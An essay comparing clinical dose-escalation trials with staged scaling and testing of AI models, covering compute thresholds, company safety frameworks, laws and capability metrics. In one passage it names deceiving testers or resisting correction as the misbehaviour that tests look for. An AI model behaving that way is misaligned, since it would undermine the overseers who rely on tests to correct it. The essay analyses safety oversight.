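# Clinical Dose Escalation as a Template for Scaling AI Systems in Stages

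## How dose escalation works in drug trials, and two ways to apply it to AI

Researchers use dose escalation to find out how much of a new drug people can safely take. They give a low dose to a few people, wait, look for harm, and give a higher dose to the next few if they find little or none. It is used mainly in phase I, the first stage of testing in humans, which in cancer medicine usually involves a few dozen patients. AI developers face a similar problem. A new model may be more capable than its predecessor, have wider permissions, such as running code or sending messages without asking, and reach more people, and nobody knows in advance at which step serious harm will begin.

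### A first-in-human trial

To set the starting dose, researchers find the highest dose at which animals show no adverse effect, estimate the human equivalent, and divide it by a safety factor that accounts for how new the drug is and how closely the animals resemble humans. Under the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017), healthy volunteers should normally start below the dose at which the drug becomes active. Cancer trials conventionally use a simpler rule. *Phase I Clinical Trial Design*, a chapter by Rubinstein and Simon from the US National Cancer Institute, gives the starting dose as a tenth of the dose that kills 10% of mice or a third of the dose that kills 10% of beagles, whichever is smaller. The dog data are needed because mouse data alone were not enough for a safe prediction for about a fifth of some 90 drugs.

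From there the dose rises by a smaller percentage at each step, until the percentage levels off. A common sequence raises it by 100%, 67%, 50%, 40%, and then 33% each time after that, so a trial that started at 10 milligrams would go to about 20, 33, 50, 70, and 93. The early steps are large because investigators expect the first doses to be far below the harmful range.

Each dose level has its own cohort, a group that receives that dose before anyone decides on the next. One member, the sentinel, normally receives the drug before the others, either alone or alongside one person on placebo. In the 2006 London trial of TGN1412, an antibody that stimulates immune cells, six healthy volunteers received the drug at ten-minute intervals, although the first symptoms took most of an hour to appear. All six became critically ill but survived (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006, *Cytokine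 Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody*). The experts who reviewed the incident wanted the first dose of such drugs to go to only one person, with enough time afterwards for reactions to develop, according to *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials*, a notice from CORDIS, the EU's research information service.

That time is the observation window. Its length depends on how long the drug stays in the body and keeps acting there, and on how much the investigators do not yet know. In a typical cancer trial design, patients enter at least seven days apart, according to *Principles of dose finding studies in cancer* (Jaki, Clive and Weir, 2013). Any window can miss later effects. The European regulator gives the example of a trial that needs only 48 hours of data for its decision and then sees a significant event on day seven. It asks reviewers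 to go back over all earlier cohorts whenever they consider a higher dose. Its rules deliberately make the wait easier to lengthen than to shorten. A sponsor can allow in advance for a longer review between cohorts, but shortening one always requires a formal amendment to the trial plan.

Investigators also decide in advance what counts as harm. *Dose Escalation Methods in Phase I Cancer Clinical Trials* (Le Tourneau, Lee and Siu, 2009) defines a dose-limiting toxicity as a toxic effect, presumably due to the drug, that is unacceptable because it is severe or irreversible and that limits further escalation. Most trials count only toxic effects that appear in the first cycle of treatment, which leaves out slow and cumulative damage.

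The last element is the stopping rule. In trials with healthy volunteers, the European Medicines Agency wants dosing to stop at once if one person has a serious reaction that the drug may have caused, or if two people in the same cohort have reactions that are severe but not classed as serious. The plan must specify whether a halt is temporary or final. Investigators may restart on their own authority only if the outcome of their review falls within conditions they set in advance, and they may not repeat a dose level that triggered a stopping rule.

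### How little three patients can tell

The best-known method for deciding whether to raise the dose is the 3+3 design, which investigators used in about 97% of phase I cancer trials published in 2007 and 2008, according to a count that Jaki and colleagues cite. Investigators treat three patients at a dose level. If none has a dose-limiting toxicity, they move up to the next level. If one does, they treat three more patients at the same level and move up only if none of the new patients has one. If two or more of the three or six patients have one, investigators stop escalating, return to the level below, and bring the total treated there to six to confirm that the dose is tolerable.

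We can calculate the strength of the evidence from p, the true chance of a dose-limiting toxicity at this level, if we assume that patients respond independently. The trial moves to the next dose if none of the first three patients has a dose-limiting toxicity, which has probability (1 − p)³, or if exactly one does and none of the next three do, which has probability 3p(1 − p)² × (1 − p)³.

| True harm rate | None of three harmed | One of three, then none of three | Chance of going up |
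|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 72.9% | 17.7% | about 91% |
| 30% | 34.3% | 15.1% | about 49% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 4.7% | about 17% |

At a dose that seriously harms three patients in ten, the trial goes higher about half the time. At a dose that harms half of them, it still goes higher about one time in six. Results from three patients also leave the true rate of harm very uncertain. If one of the three is harmed, Jaki and colleagues calculate a 95% confidence interval of 0.8% to 90.6%. If none is harmed, Rubinstein and Simon conclude with 90% confidence only that the rate is below 55%.

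The full procedure catches harmful doses more reliably than any single cohort, because a trial must pass each level before moving to the next. A drug whose next two levels have true harm rates of 30% and 50% has about an 8% chance of passing both (0.49 × 0.17). Rubinstein and Simon report from simulations that the harm rate at the dose finally chosen has an 85–90% chance of falling between roughly 10% and 45%. That range is broad, and it depends on harm rising gradually across closely spaced levels. If the rate jumped from 5% at one level to 70% at the next, investigators would pass the lower level 97% of the time and discover the danger only by treating patients at the higher one.

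Escalating doses slowly can also harm patients. At the M.D. Anderson Cancer Center between 1991 and 1993, 23% of phase I patients received less than half the dose that the trial eventually found tolerable, which is likely to mean no benefit for people with advanced cancer. Jaki and colleagues do not recommend the 3+3 design, on statistical and practical grounds, and prefer designs that fit a curve to the data from every dose level. They suspect that the 3+3 design is still used because it is so easy to explain.

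### The dose given and the dose received

The dose a doctor gives differs from exposure, the amount that reaches the patient's blood. Pharmacologists measure exposure as peak concentration or as concentration added up over time. The European regulator considers expected exposure a better guide than dose for comparing people with animals, and it asks investigators to judge a cohort by its most exposed member rather than its average.

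The same dose can lead to very different exposure. Rubinstein and Simon describe I-Dox, a cancer drug that the human body, unlike the mouse's, converted into a second toxic compound, which reached ten times the concentration of the original. Patients given equal doses of another drug, HMBA, had very unequal exposure, but exposure predicted toxicity, so doctors could adjust each patient's dose accordingly. Exposure to a third drug, CI-941, also varied between patients but predicted toxicity no better than dose did, so measuring it would not have helped the investigators. Some trials plan in terms of exposure from the start. In *A phase I study of pazopanib in combination with escalating doses*, the investigators defined each step of radioactive iodine by the radiation that blood and marrow would absorb, up to a planned 150 rad.

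Like a doctor choosing a dose, an AI developer decides how much computation to use in training. The resulting ability is more like exposure, because two models trained with the same amount of computation can differ considerably in what they can do. The developer also decides who may use a model, but has much less control over how heavily those people come to rely on it.

### Cancer patients and healthy volunteers

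The 3+3 design comes from oncology, where investigators typically aim for a dose at which 20% to 33% of patients suffer a dose-limiting toxicity. They accept this much harm because other treatments have failed for most of their patients, and because they assume that benefit and toxicity rise together for the older cell-killing drugs, so the highest tolerable dose is probably the most useful one. These reasons don't apply to healthy volunteers, who can expect no medical benefit, and the European Medicines Agency considers it inappropriate to look for a maximum tolerated dose in them.

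The 3+3 rule lets escalation continue after one patient in six has been seriously harmed, and anyone who applies the rule to AI accepts the same tolerance for harm. The people affected by a public release are much more like healthy volunteers than like patients. Few of them have run out of alternatives, and many never agreed to take part, so public releases call for the volunteers' rule, under which one serious event is enough to stop. Tests in a sealed environment are an exception, because a model can fail often there without hurting anyone, and developers can reasonably accept frequent failures in order to learn.

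### Model as patient, model as drug

A drug trial has a patient, a drug and a dose. It is not obvious what each corresponds to in AI, but two mappings make sense, and they lead to different plans.

One way to apply dose escalation to AI is to treat the model as the patient and training as the dose. Developers train a model at one scale and test it for misbehaviour, such as deceiving testers or resisting correction, which is the equivalent of toxicity. The other way is to treat the model as the drug and society as the patient. The dose is then how capable the model is, how much it may do without asking permission, and how many people it reaches, and toxicity is harm in the world.

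| Part of the trial | Model as patient | Model as drug |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what receives the dose | A model in training | Users and bystanders |
| Dose | Amount of training | Capability, permissions, breadth of release |
| Cohort | Models trained at one scale, often only one | People with access at one stage |
| Sentinel | A small trial run | The developer's own staff or a few testers |
| Observation window | Testing after a stage of training | Time between one stage of release and the next |
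| Dose-limiting event | Misbehaviour in tests | Serious harm, or a near miss, in use |
| Halt | No larger training run | No wider access, no new permissions |

The same model can pass on one reading and fail on the other. A model that follows its instructions faithfully in every test is healthy when viewed as the patient, but it may be the strongest dose yet given when viewed as the drug, because a faithful and capable assistant is also useful to users with bad intentions. The reverse case is a model that often misbehaves in tests but is too weak and too confined to do any damage.

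The arithmetic of the 3+3 design also does not transfer cleanly to AI, because it treats each patient as an independent sample. If the model is the patient, a thousand copies of it are in effect one patient, so a thousand clean tests are weak evidence about what the next training run will produce. When the model is instead treated as the drug, its users are separate people, but a single flaw can reach all of them on the same day, and one malicious user can harm many others.

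### What Schons found when comparing AI developers with drug companies

Most writers who look to medicine for lessons on AI have focused on the regulator, above all the US Food and Drug Administration. *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies* (Schons, 2024) focuses on the companies. Schons, a physician who has worked in clinical trials, treats the model as the drug throughout, with customers and their IT systems as the study subjects.

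The first way to apply the drug model to AI concerns spending. Schons estimates that drug developers spend 50–90% of their research and development budget on safety and quality, while AI developers spend a low single-digit percentage. Schons proposes that AI developers spend at least a tenth as much on assurance as on training. The gap is probably real, but both figures are uncertain. The drug figure includes all spending on clinical trials and failed candidates, although trials also test whether a drug works and many candidates fail because they don't work. The AI figure rests on a rough estimate and on what industry insiders told Schons.

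Drug trials and AI development also differ in who checks the work. A drug company works with contract research organisations, ethics committees, independent safety boards and physicians, who can lose their licences or go to prison for misconduct. In the same table, Schons lists ethics committees, safety committees, auditors and public registers as "not a standard" for AI. Schons also objects that AI developers test in one setting and release into many others, whereas regulators approve a drug for a stated group of patients, and a changed product needs new studies.

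The proposal most relevant to dose escalation is statistical. Schons observes that developers typically test whether a model could help someone do serious damage by asking three to ten experts to try. If none succeeds, another team might still have done so, if only by luck. Schons applies the rule of three, under which n attempts without a success give 95% confidence that the true success rate is below about 3/n. About 3,000 failed attempts would therefore support the claim that fewer than one team in a thousand could succeed. At about $1 million per team, this would cost $3 billion, about a hundred times Schons's estimate for a large late-stage drug trial. To reduce the cost, Schons suggests narrowing the model, for instance by training it only on code, so that there are fewer dangers to test for.

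Schons also compares the stages of drug development with those of AI development as they stood in late 2024. The early stages match fairly well, and gradual public rollout corresponds to phase IV, the monitoring of drugs already on the market. But AI had no controlled real-world testing to match phases I to III, where dose escalation takes place. Schons warns that the analogy is limited, because drug trials look for accidental harm to the person taking the drug and were not designed to find out whether someone might use it to harm other people, which is a large part of the worry about AI.

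### Five tests for a dose variable

Escalation needs a dose variable, the quantity that researchers increase in stages. The way drug trials work suggests five tests for this variable. Researchers must be able to set it in advance, measure it, raise it in small steps, and lower it again, and harm must increase with the dose.

Dose escalation can be planned because investigators set the doses in advance. In the 3+3 design, they fix the dose levels before the first patient arrives. A quantity they can learn only afterwards may be a good measure of exposure or a reason to stop, but they can't write it into a protocol as the next step. Even in pharmacy, the dose can be hard to measure. At very low concentrations, some of a drug can stick to the wall of its container, so the patient receives less than the labeled dose.

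The leap from 5% to 70% shows why small steps matter. The European Medicines Agency asks sponsors to state the largest permissible increase between cohorts and to make steps smaller where harm rises steeply with dose. By contrast, a developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, goes from a few users to anyone at all in one step. Nobody can lower the dose afterward, because nobody can recall the copies. Doctors have a similar concern on a smaller scale. They may prefer a slow infusion to a single injection because they can stop an infusion halfway, and they regard a drug that binds irreversibly to its target as more uncertain.

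The most important requirement is that harm rises with the dose, and in medicine this is an assumption. Le Tourneau and colleagues trace it to the era of cell-killing cancer drugs and note that newer drugs aimed at particular molecules may follow a different curve. Where the assumption fails, a safe result at one level no longer shows that lower levels are safe, and returning to a lower level can't be relied on to reduce harm. For AI, it could fail whether the dose is a model's size or an agent's permissions. A larger model might misbehave less than a smaller one because it understands its instructions better, and an agent with few permissions might do more damage than one with many if its users trust the restrictions and stop watching it.

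## Training compute as the dose

Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic used to train a model. It looks more like a dose in milligrams than any other quantity a developer could raise in stages, because the developer chooses it before the run starts, it has a unit, and for several years more of it reliably produced a more capable model. Companies and legislators wrote rules based on it. The laws still depend on it, but the leading companies have stopped using it to decide when to test their models.

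### Counting the operations

The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. We can count FLOPs from the model or from the hardware.

Training compute can be estimated from the number of parameters (the adjustable values that training sets) and the number of tokens (the pieces of words the model learns from). For each token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about twice as much arithmetic as the prediction, for a total of roughly six operations per parameter per token. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and learned from about 300 billion tokens. Six times the product of those two numbers is about 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

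Someone who doesn't know these figures can instead estimate training compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, the length of the run and the share of top speed they reach in practice. Ten thousand chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, running at 40% of that speed for 100 days, perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Neither method defines what to include in the total. Developers also use compute for failed runs, small experiments, generating training text with older models, and further training after the main run, so two people could honestly report different totals for the same model.

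### Effective compute

Training achieves more per FLOP today than it did in 2020, because researchers keep finding better methods. Effective compute corrects for this by multiplying the raw count by the gain in algorithmic efficiency. If a new method produces an equally good model with a third of the arithmetic, a run using it counts for three times its raw total. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines effective compute more formally as a measure of a model's performance that uses scaling laws to combine model size, dataset size, algorithmic progress and compute into one number. Scaling laws are the regular relationships researchers have found between the size of a training run and the model's log-perplexity, its average error in predicting the next piece of unseen text.

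Google DeepMind also roughly equates six times the effective compute with a model 2 to 2.5 times as large. Developers get the best results by enlarging the model and its dataset together, and training compute is proportional to the product of their sizes. A model 2.45 times as large with 2.45 times the data therefore takes six times the compute, which is consistent with the upper figure.

Effective compute is the product of raw compute and efficiency, so it grows much faster than either one. If raw compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, and a fourfold step takes ln 4 / ln 15 = 0.51 years, or about six months. If efficiency grows sixfold instead, effective compute grows thirtyfold a year and a fourfold step takes about five months.

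Efficiency is the uncertain part. Researchers estimate it by comparing how much compute older and newer models needed to reach the same score. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance was halving about every eight months (plausible range five to 14 months). That is an efficiency gain of a little under threefold a year (range about 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold).

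The spread in estimates of the efficiency gain has little effect on the testing schedule. With raw compute growing fivefold a year, a fourfold step takes between about five and seven and a half months across the whole range. The spread matters more when comparing two models trained years apart. After two years, the highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of more than eight, which is more than a fourfold step.

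### Compute steps as a signal to test

The first company safety policies used multiples of effective compute to decide when staff should test for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set the smallest multiple. It required staff to test as often as necessary to catch any non-trivial change in capability, including whenever effective compute had more than doubled or researchers had made a major algorithmic breakthrough. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, May 2024) presented Google DeepMind's framework, which aimed for tests at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model.

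Around the time of the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023, Anthropic described its policy as testing "at regular intervals along the compute scaling curve". *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that measures dangerous capabilities, quotes the version of the policy that took effect in May 2025. Under that version, a model needed a full assessment if it was "notably more capable" than the last model fully assessed, which meant a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. Anthropic measured those improvements in calendar time because it had no metric for how much they added.

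A testing interval protects people only if the tests give a warning early enough. Google DeepMind therefore planned tests whose warning sign was a pass, and it was confident that a model would pass them before it came within a sixfold increase, or three months of fine-tuning, of a dangerous level. If a model did not pass, staff could keep scaling it until the next round. Anthropic's first policy had a similar sixfold buffer. In October 2024, Anthropic reported in its policy's change log (Anthropic, 2026) that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish that buffer, and that its techniques could not predict one with confidence. It had relied instead on observation and rough predictions, and it considered the risk minimal because capabilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale.

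Anthropic also reported that it had finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it lengthened the interval to six months so that testers would not have to rush. A longer interval is the cautious choice in a drug trial because nobody raises the dose in the meantime, but AI developers can keep training between tests. At fifteenfold growth a year, effective compute roughly doubles in three months and nearly quadruples in six. The longer interval therefore allows better tests, but the model may have changed more since the last round.

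The table shows how long each step takes under the two growth rates above, and how many 33% increases would compound to the same multiple. A typical cancer trial's dose sequence ends with increases of that size.

| Step in effective compute | Time at 15x a year | Time at 30x a year | Equivalent number of 33% dose increases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x (OpenAI, 2023) | 3.1 months | 2.4 months | 2.4 |
| 4x (Anthropic, 2025) | 6.1 months | 4.9 months | 4.8 |
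| 6x (Google DeepMind, 2024) | 7.9 months | 6.3 months | 6.2 |

Only OpenAI's doubling is within the range of clinical dose increases, and only at the start of a trial. Later clinical increases are smaller, but each company used the same multiple however close its models were to a dangerous level. A fourfold step near that level would be like skipping about four cohorts in a trial.

The comparison is too harsh, though, because steps should be compared by how much they change the harm. The error that scaling laws predict falls slowly as compute rises, so a fourfold increase in compute may make less difference to a model than a doubled dose makes to a patient. It may also make more, if some dangerous skill appears abruptly. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation of its analysis that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale.

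### What companies use in late 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, schedules a main safety report every three to six months. The company must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed, and within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. Effective compute remains only in a footnote that defines a doubled rate of progress. If compute and efficiency each grow threefold in a normal year, effective compute grows ninefold, and a year at double the rate would bring 81-fold growth.

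Google DeepMind now works from capability levels. Under the third version of its framework, which METR quotes, the company assesses a frontier model before the first external release and again when a later version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. The April update, *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), keeps that structure and, according to the commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, adds lower levels at which a model is assessed before it reaches a critical one.

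METR's comparison describes the second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which covered every frontier model the company planned to release. It also covered agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) that substantially advanced the frontier, even if only OpenAI's staff used them. The framework included major changes in how people could use an existing model, and updates that brought unexpectedly large gains. A developer following this list would decide whether to test a model based on what it could do or how it would be deployed, without estimating its compute.

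Compute still plays a part in company practice. In the same comparison, the South Korean company Naver planned to test every quarter, or sooner if performance had grown sixfold, and it used the amount of computing as an indicator of that growth. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists training compute as one possible trigger for lighter tests, along with time, stage of development, user access and the compute used for answering.

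### The legal thresholds

Legislators use compute differently. They set a single figure, and a developer whose model exceeds it takes on duties.

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk (Caputo, 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*). Its provider must then evaluate and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can also apply these duties to a model below the threshold on the basis of its capabilities.

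California's Senate Bill 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times higher, and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total. Developers above it must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents to the state. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same threshold and requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. A 2023 US executive order also set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, but President Trump revoked it on his first day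 back in office.

The imaginary cluster of ten thousand chips would cross the European line after about 29 days and the American ones after about 290.

None of these laws sets the size of the next step. In a drug trial, the closest equivalent to a compute threshold would be the rule that decides which substances need a trial at all. A developer that goes from 2 × 10²⁶ to 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP crosses no further legal threshold, although the increase is larger than any of the steps at which companies once promised to test. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the models that fall under Californian and European law, while its separate Preparedness Framework does not depend on legal compute thresholds.

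### Compute and the five tests

Raw compute meets most of the requirements for a dose variable. Developers set it in advance when they reserve chips and fix the length of a run, and they can measure it, subject to the accounting problems above. They can also divide it finely, because they can save a copy of the model at any point in training and test it before continuing. If a developer plans a run with fifteen times the effective compute of its last model, testing at every fourfold increase would mean one test about 27% of the way through and another at the end. Testing at every doubling would add tests at about 13% and 53%.

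A developer can lower the dose in a limited sense by withdrawing a model and going back to the previous one, as long as it has kept the newer model's weights private. It cannot remove compute from a trained model.

Effective compute works less well as a dose than raw compute, because nobody knows how efficient a new method is until they have trained something with it. Under the Anthropic policy that METR quotes, the fourfold increase in effective compute was a measure of how much better a model performed on automated tests. That makes effective compute more like exposure, which doctors measure after giving the dose. A developer can plan a run at 10²⁶ FLOP but can only estimate its effective compute beforehand.

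### Whether harm rises with compute

The weak point in treating training compute as the dose is the requirement that harm increase with the dose. Compute could plausibly predict only the capability part of harm, and the link between compute and capability has weakened.

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and the more capable GPT-5 in August. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, though OpenAI has published neither figure. If Epoch is right, the more capable model had the lower dose, and a rule that required testing only when raw training compute rose would not have required testing GPT-5.

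One reason this can happen is reinforcement learning. The older stage, pre-training, teaches a model to predict text. In reinforcement learning, the model then attempts problems with checkable answers, and the developer's software strengthens the reasoning that led to correct ones. This stage used very little compute at first. Suppose it added 1% to the pre-training compute of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and its successor, o3, used ten times as much reinforcement learning compute with the same amount of pre-training. Total training compute would rise by only about 9%, from 1.01 to 1.10 times the pre-training amount, despite the tenfold increase in reinforcement learning.

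That blind spot may have been temporary. xAI's launch presentation for Grok 4 in July 2025 included a chart showing about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. From that point, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total by 5.5, which would have set off the old 2x and 4x triggers and nearly reached the 6x one. The two kinds of compute still have different effects, so models with the same total can differ in capability.

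Inference compute, the compute a model uses to answer, is a more lasting problem because it isn't part of training. A reasoning model can work through a long chain of intermediate steps before it replies, and each step uses compute. In OpenAI's launch charts for o1, a hundredfold increase in compute per answer raised the score on AIME, a competition math exam, from roughly 20% to 80%. A hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it from about 33% to 66%, so a tenfold increase in that training raised the score about as much as a threefold increase in inference compute.

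The same kind of comparison suggests that the first reasoning models improved mostly because reinforcement learning taught them to make good use of much longer chains of reasoning, around thirty times longer in one example. Reinforcement learning also improved answers somewhat when the model could use no more steps than before. The developer's training costs barely changed, but an answer that used the full length of reasoning cost about thirty times as much.

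As a rough rule, a thousandfold increase in inference compute gives about the same improvement as a hundredfold increase in training compute. Pre-training compute also grew roughly a hundredfold from each numbered GPT model to the next, up to GPT-4. So someone with enough money could get something like an extra generation of capability from a model without training it further. These ratios come from a few models and mostly from mathematics problems, and companies keep their training figures confidential, so the ratios could be quite wrong for other skills or newer systems.

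People who use the same model can have very different exposures, as patients on HMBA did, but users partly control theirs. Testers can respond by looking for the highest exposure a user could reach. In the version of its framework that METR quotes, OpenAI says it tests with the most capable settings available and treats any single round of tests as a lower bound on what a model could do in use.

Inference compute also weakens the legal thresholds. Caputo argues that the EU's wording, which refers to cumulative training compute, would have to be read quite broadly to cover reasoning models. California's definition explicitly includes compute used for reinforcement learning, but it doesn't cover compute used to answer users.

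### Why some still defend compute

The best argument for using compute as the dose is that a developer's compute plan is one of the few things anyone can know about a model before it exists and can be tested. Caputo criticizes laws built on pre-training but also describes the advantages of compute. Large runs need scarce chips and a lot of energy, so regulators can track who is preparing one. Scaling laws give them a rough idea of what the run will produce, which leaves time to prepare. And because only rich companies can afford such runs, the rules don't burden small developers and ordinary users. Regulators would struggle to get comparable information about a company's training methods, which are trade secrets.

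Caputo worries that these advantages will fade if companies can reach the frontier by other routes, because regulators could then no longer rely on watching a handful of large firms. He proposes more transparency from developers and closer monitoring of other inputs, including data, inference compute and algorithmic innovation.

The defence and the criticism are compatible if compute is used only to decide when to test a model. A large increase is a good reason to test, and a known increase helps with scheduling, but a small increase is a poor reason to skip testing, as GPT-5 shows. Anthropic's 2025 rule partly allowed for this. A model below the fourfold mark normally needed no further testing, but six months of accumulated improvements would require it, and the officer in charge could order it at any time.

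Companies are also giving more weight to the period before a training run. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic delayed pre-training of its next frontier model from November by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legally requiring companies to assess a new frontier model's alignment, monitoring and security risks before they start training it. An assessor at that stage would have the compute plan and the previous model's record, but no new model to examine.

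## Measured capability as the dose

Once training has begun, testers can measure the model's capabilities. If compute is the dose a developer gives, capability is closer to exposure, and may likewise predict harm better than compute does. A rule based on capability would have required tests of GPT-5 regardless of its training compute.

Capability has no agreed unit. Developers and outside researchers measure it in four main ways: how well a model predicts text, the length of task it can complete, its combined score across many tests, and the level of danger it is assigned.

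### Log-perplexity

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposed log-perplexity as a common measure for comparing developers' models and, eventually, for setting shared limits on them.

To calculate log-perplexity, testers run the model on text it did not see in training. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Testers take the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then average these values over the whole text. If a model gave the correct tokens in a three-token text probabilities of 90%, 50% and 10%, its log-perplexity would be (0.11 + 0.69 + 2.30) / 3, or about 1.03. Most of that total comes from the token it gave a probability of 10%.

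*OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* (Hindustan Times) reports that OpenAI's test text is a fixed snapshot of its own code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on that text and GPT-4 about 0.91, and OpenAI's Pachocki links scores below 0.8 with the appearance of new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. According to *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (The Vanguard USA, 2026), he also wrote that a model at about 0.76 began to solve open mathematics problems that OpenAI had been posing to its models, and that the company expects further abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. The last column of the table converts each score into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model gave to the right token, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

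| Model or ability | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 44% |
| New cybersecurity and mathematics abilities | below 0.8 | above 45% |
| Open mathematics problems solved | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Further new abilities expected | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% |

The differences look small. But the step from 0.76 to the expected window is about as large as the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

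Pachocki favors the metric because, he argues, new abilities originate in pre-training and later stages such as reinforcement learning mostly draw them out. He also expects it to stay informative longer than benchmarks, because the tests that suited GPT-2 and GPT-3 were largely useless by GPT-4. The score already includes the gains from better pre-training methods, which users of effective compute have to estimate. The AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee who was writing in a personal capacity and considered the metric much better than compute alone for this reason.

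Microsoft provided the first figure from another company. Its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, reported a score of 0.819 for MAI-2 Base on OpenAI's test set, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. The scores are comparable because OpenAI let Microsoft use the data and both companies use the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Suleyman called this access a special case.

### What log-perplexity leaves out

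Mint's *Explained* sets out four weaknesses that Pachocki himself listed. Developers train on different mixtures of data and test on different texts. The score does not correspond to any task that people care about. Reasoning step by step before answering makes a model much more capable without lowering its perplexity. And nobody knows the lowest possible score, because part of any text is unpredictable.

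The most serious of these problems for anyone who wants to use the score as a dose is that it leaves out what reasoning contributes. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. OpenAI's models improved a great deal in that time, almost entirely through reinforcement learning and other work after pre-training. The score then began to fall again with GPT-5.3. Similarly, a doctor who measured only the original I-Dox in a patient's blood would have missed the more concentrated compound that the body made from it.

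A change of tokenizer may explain part of the flat stretch. Suppose an old tokenizer splits a piece of code into 300 tokens and a new one splits it into 270. A model with a total error of 270 on that code has an error per token of 0.90 with the first and 1.00 with the second, although its predictions are equally good. OpenAI moved to a tokenizer with a larger vocabulary for GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart does not correct for the switch. If it doesn't, the later models are better than they look. Suleyman suggests reporting the error per byte of text instead, which removes the effect of the tokenizer but not of the choice of text. A model trained mostly on novels would still look less advanced on a test made of code.

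The size of a step is hard to judge because the floor, the lowest possible score, is unknown. If the floor is 0.60, going from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 38% of the reducible error. If it is 0.30, the same step removes 13%. Pachocki expects small improvements near the floor to bring larger gains in ability, so a rule with equal steps in log-perplexity would become riskier as models improved.

Other critics doubt how much can be learned about particular abilities from the scores. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of AI, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. Pachocki agrees that this was not clear beforehand. Mowshowitz adds that abilities and scores both improve over time, so it is unclear how much of the leap in mathematics was caused by the fall in log-perplexity. He also reports that Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI scaling,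 worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, since OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small. In PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Google DeepMind researchers object that a low score does not prove accuracy. A model that predicts human writing well should also predict people's common mistakes.

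These objections weaken any claim that 0.70 is dangerous and 0.71 is safe. They matter less when a company only compares each new base model with its previous one, on the same text and with the same tokenizer, and treats a large fall as a reason for extra testing.

### Time horizons

A time horizon measures what a finished system can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task that METR expects an AI agent to complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is the time a human expert would need.

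METR first estimates how long people take to complete each of a set of software tasks. The version that METR (2026) introduced in January had 228 tasks, of which 31 took people eight hours or longer. An agent built on the model then attempts the tasks, and software checks the results. METR plots the success rate against the human time and fits a curve, which has the form:

success rate = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b log₂ t))

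Here t is the time a human needs for the task, a reflects how strong the model is, and b is how steeply its success falls each time the task doubles in length. At the 50% horizon, a − b log₂ t is zero, so t is 2^(a/b). The 80% horizon is shorter by a factor of 2^(1.39/b). For Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, METR's figures were about 16 hours at 50% success and 4 hours at 80%, a factor of four.

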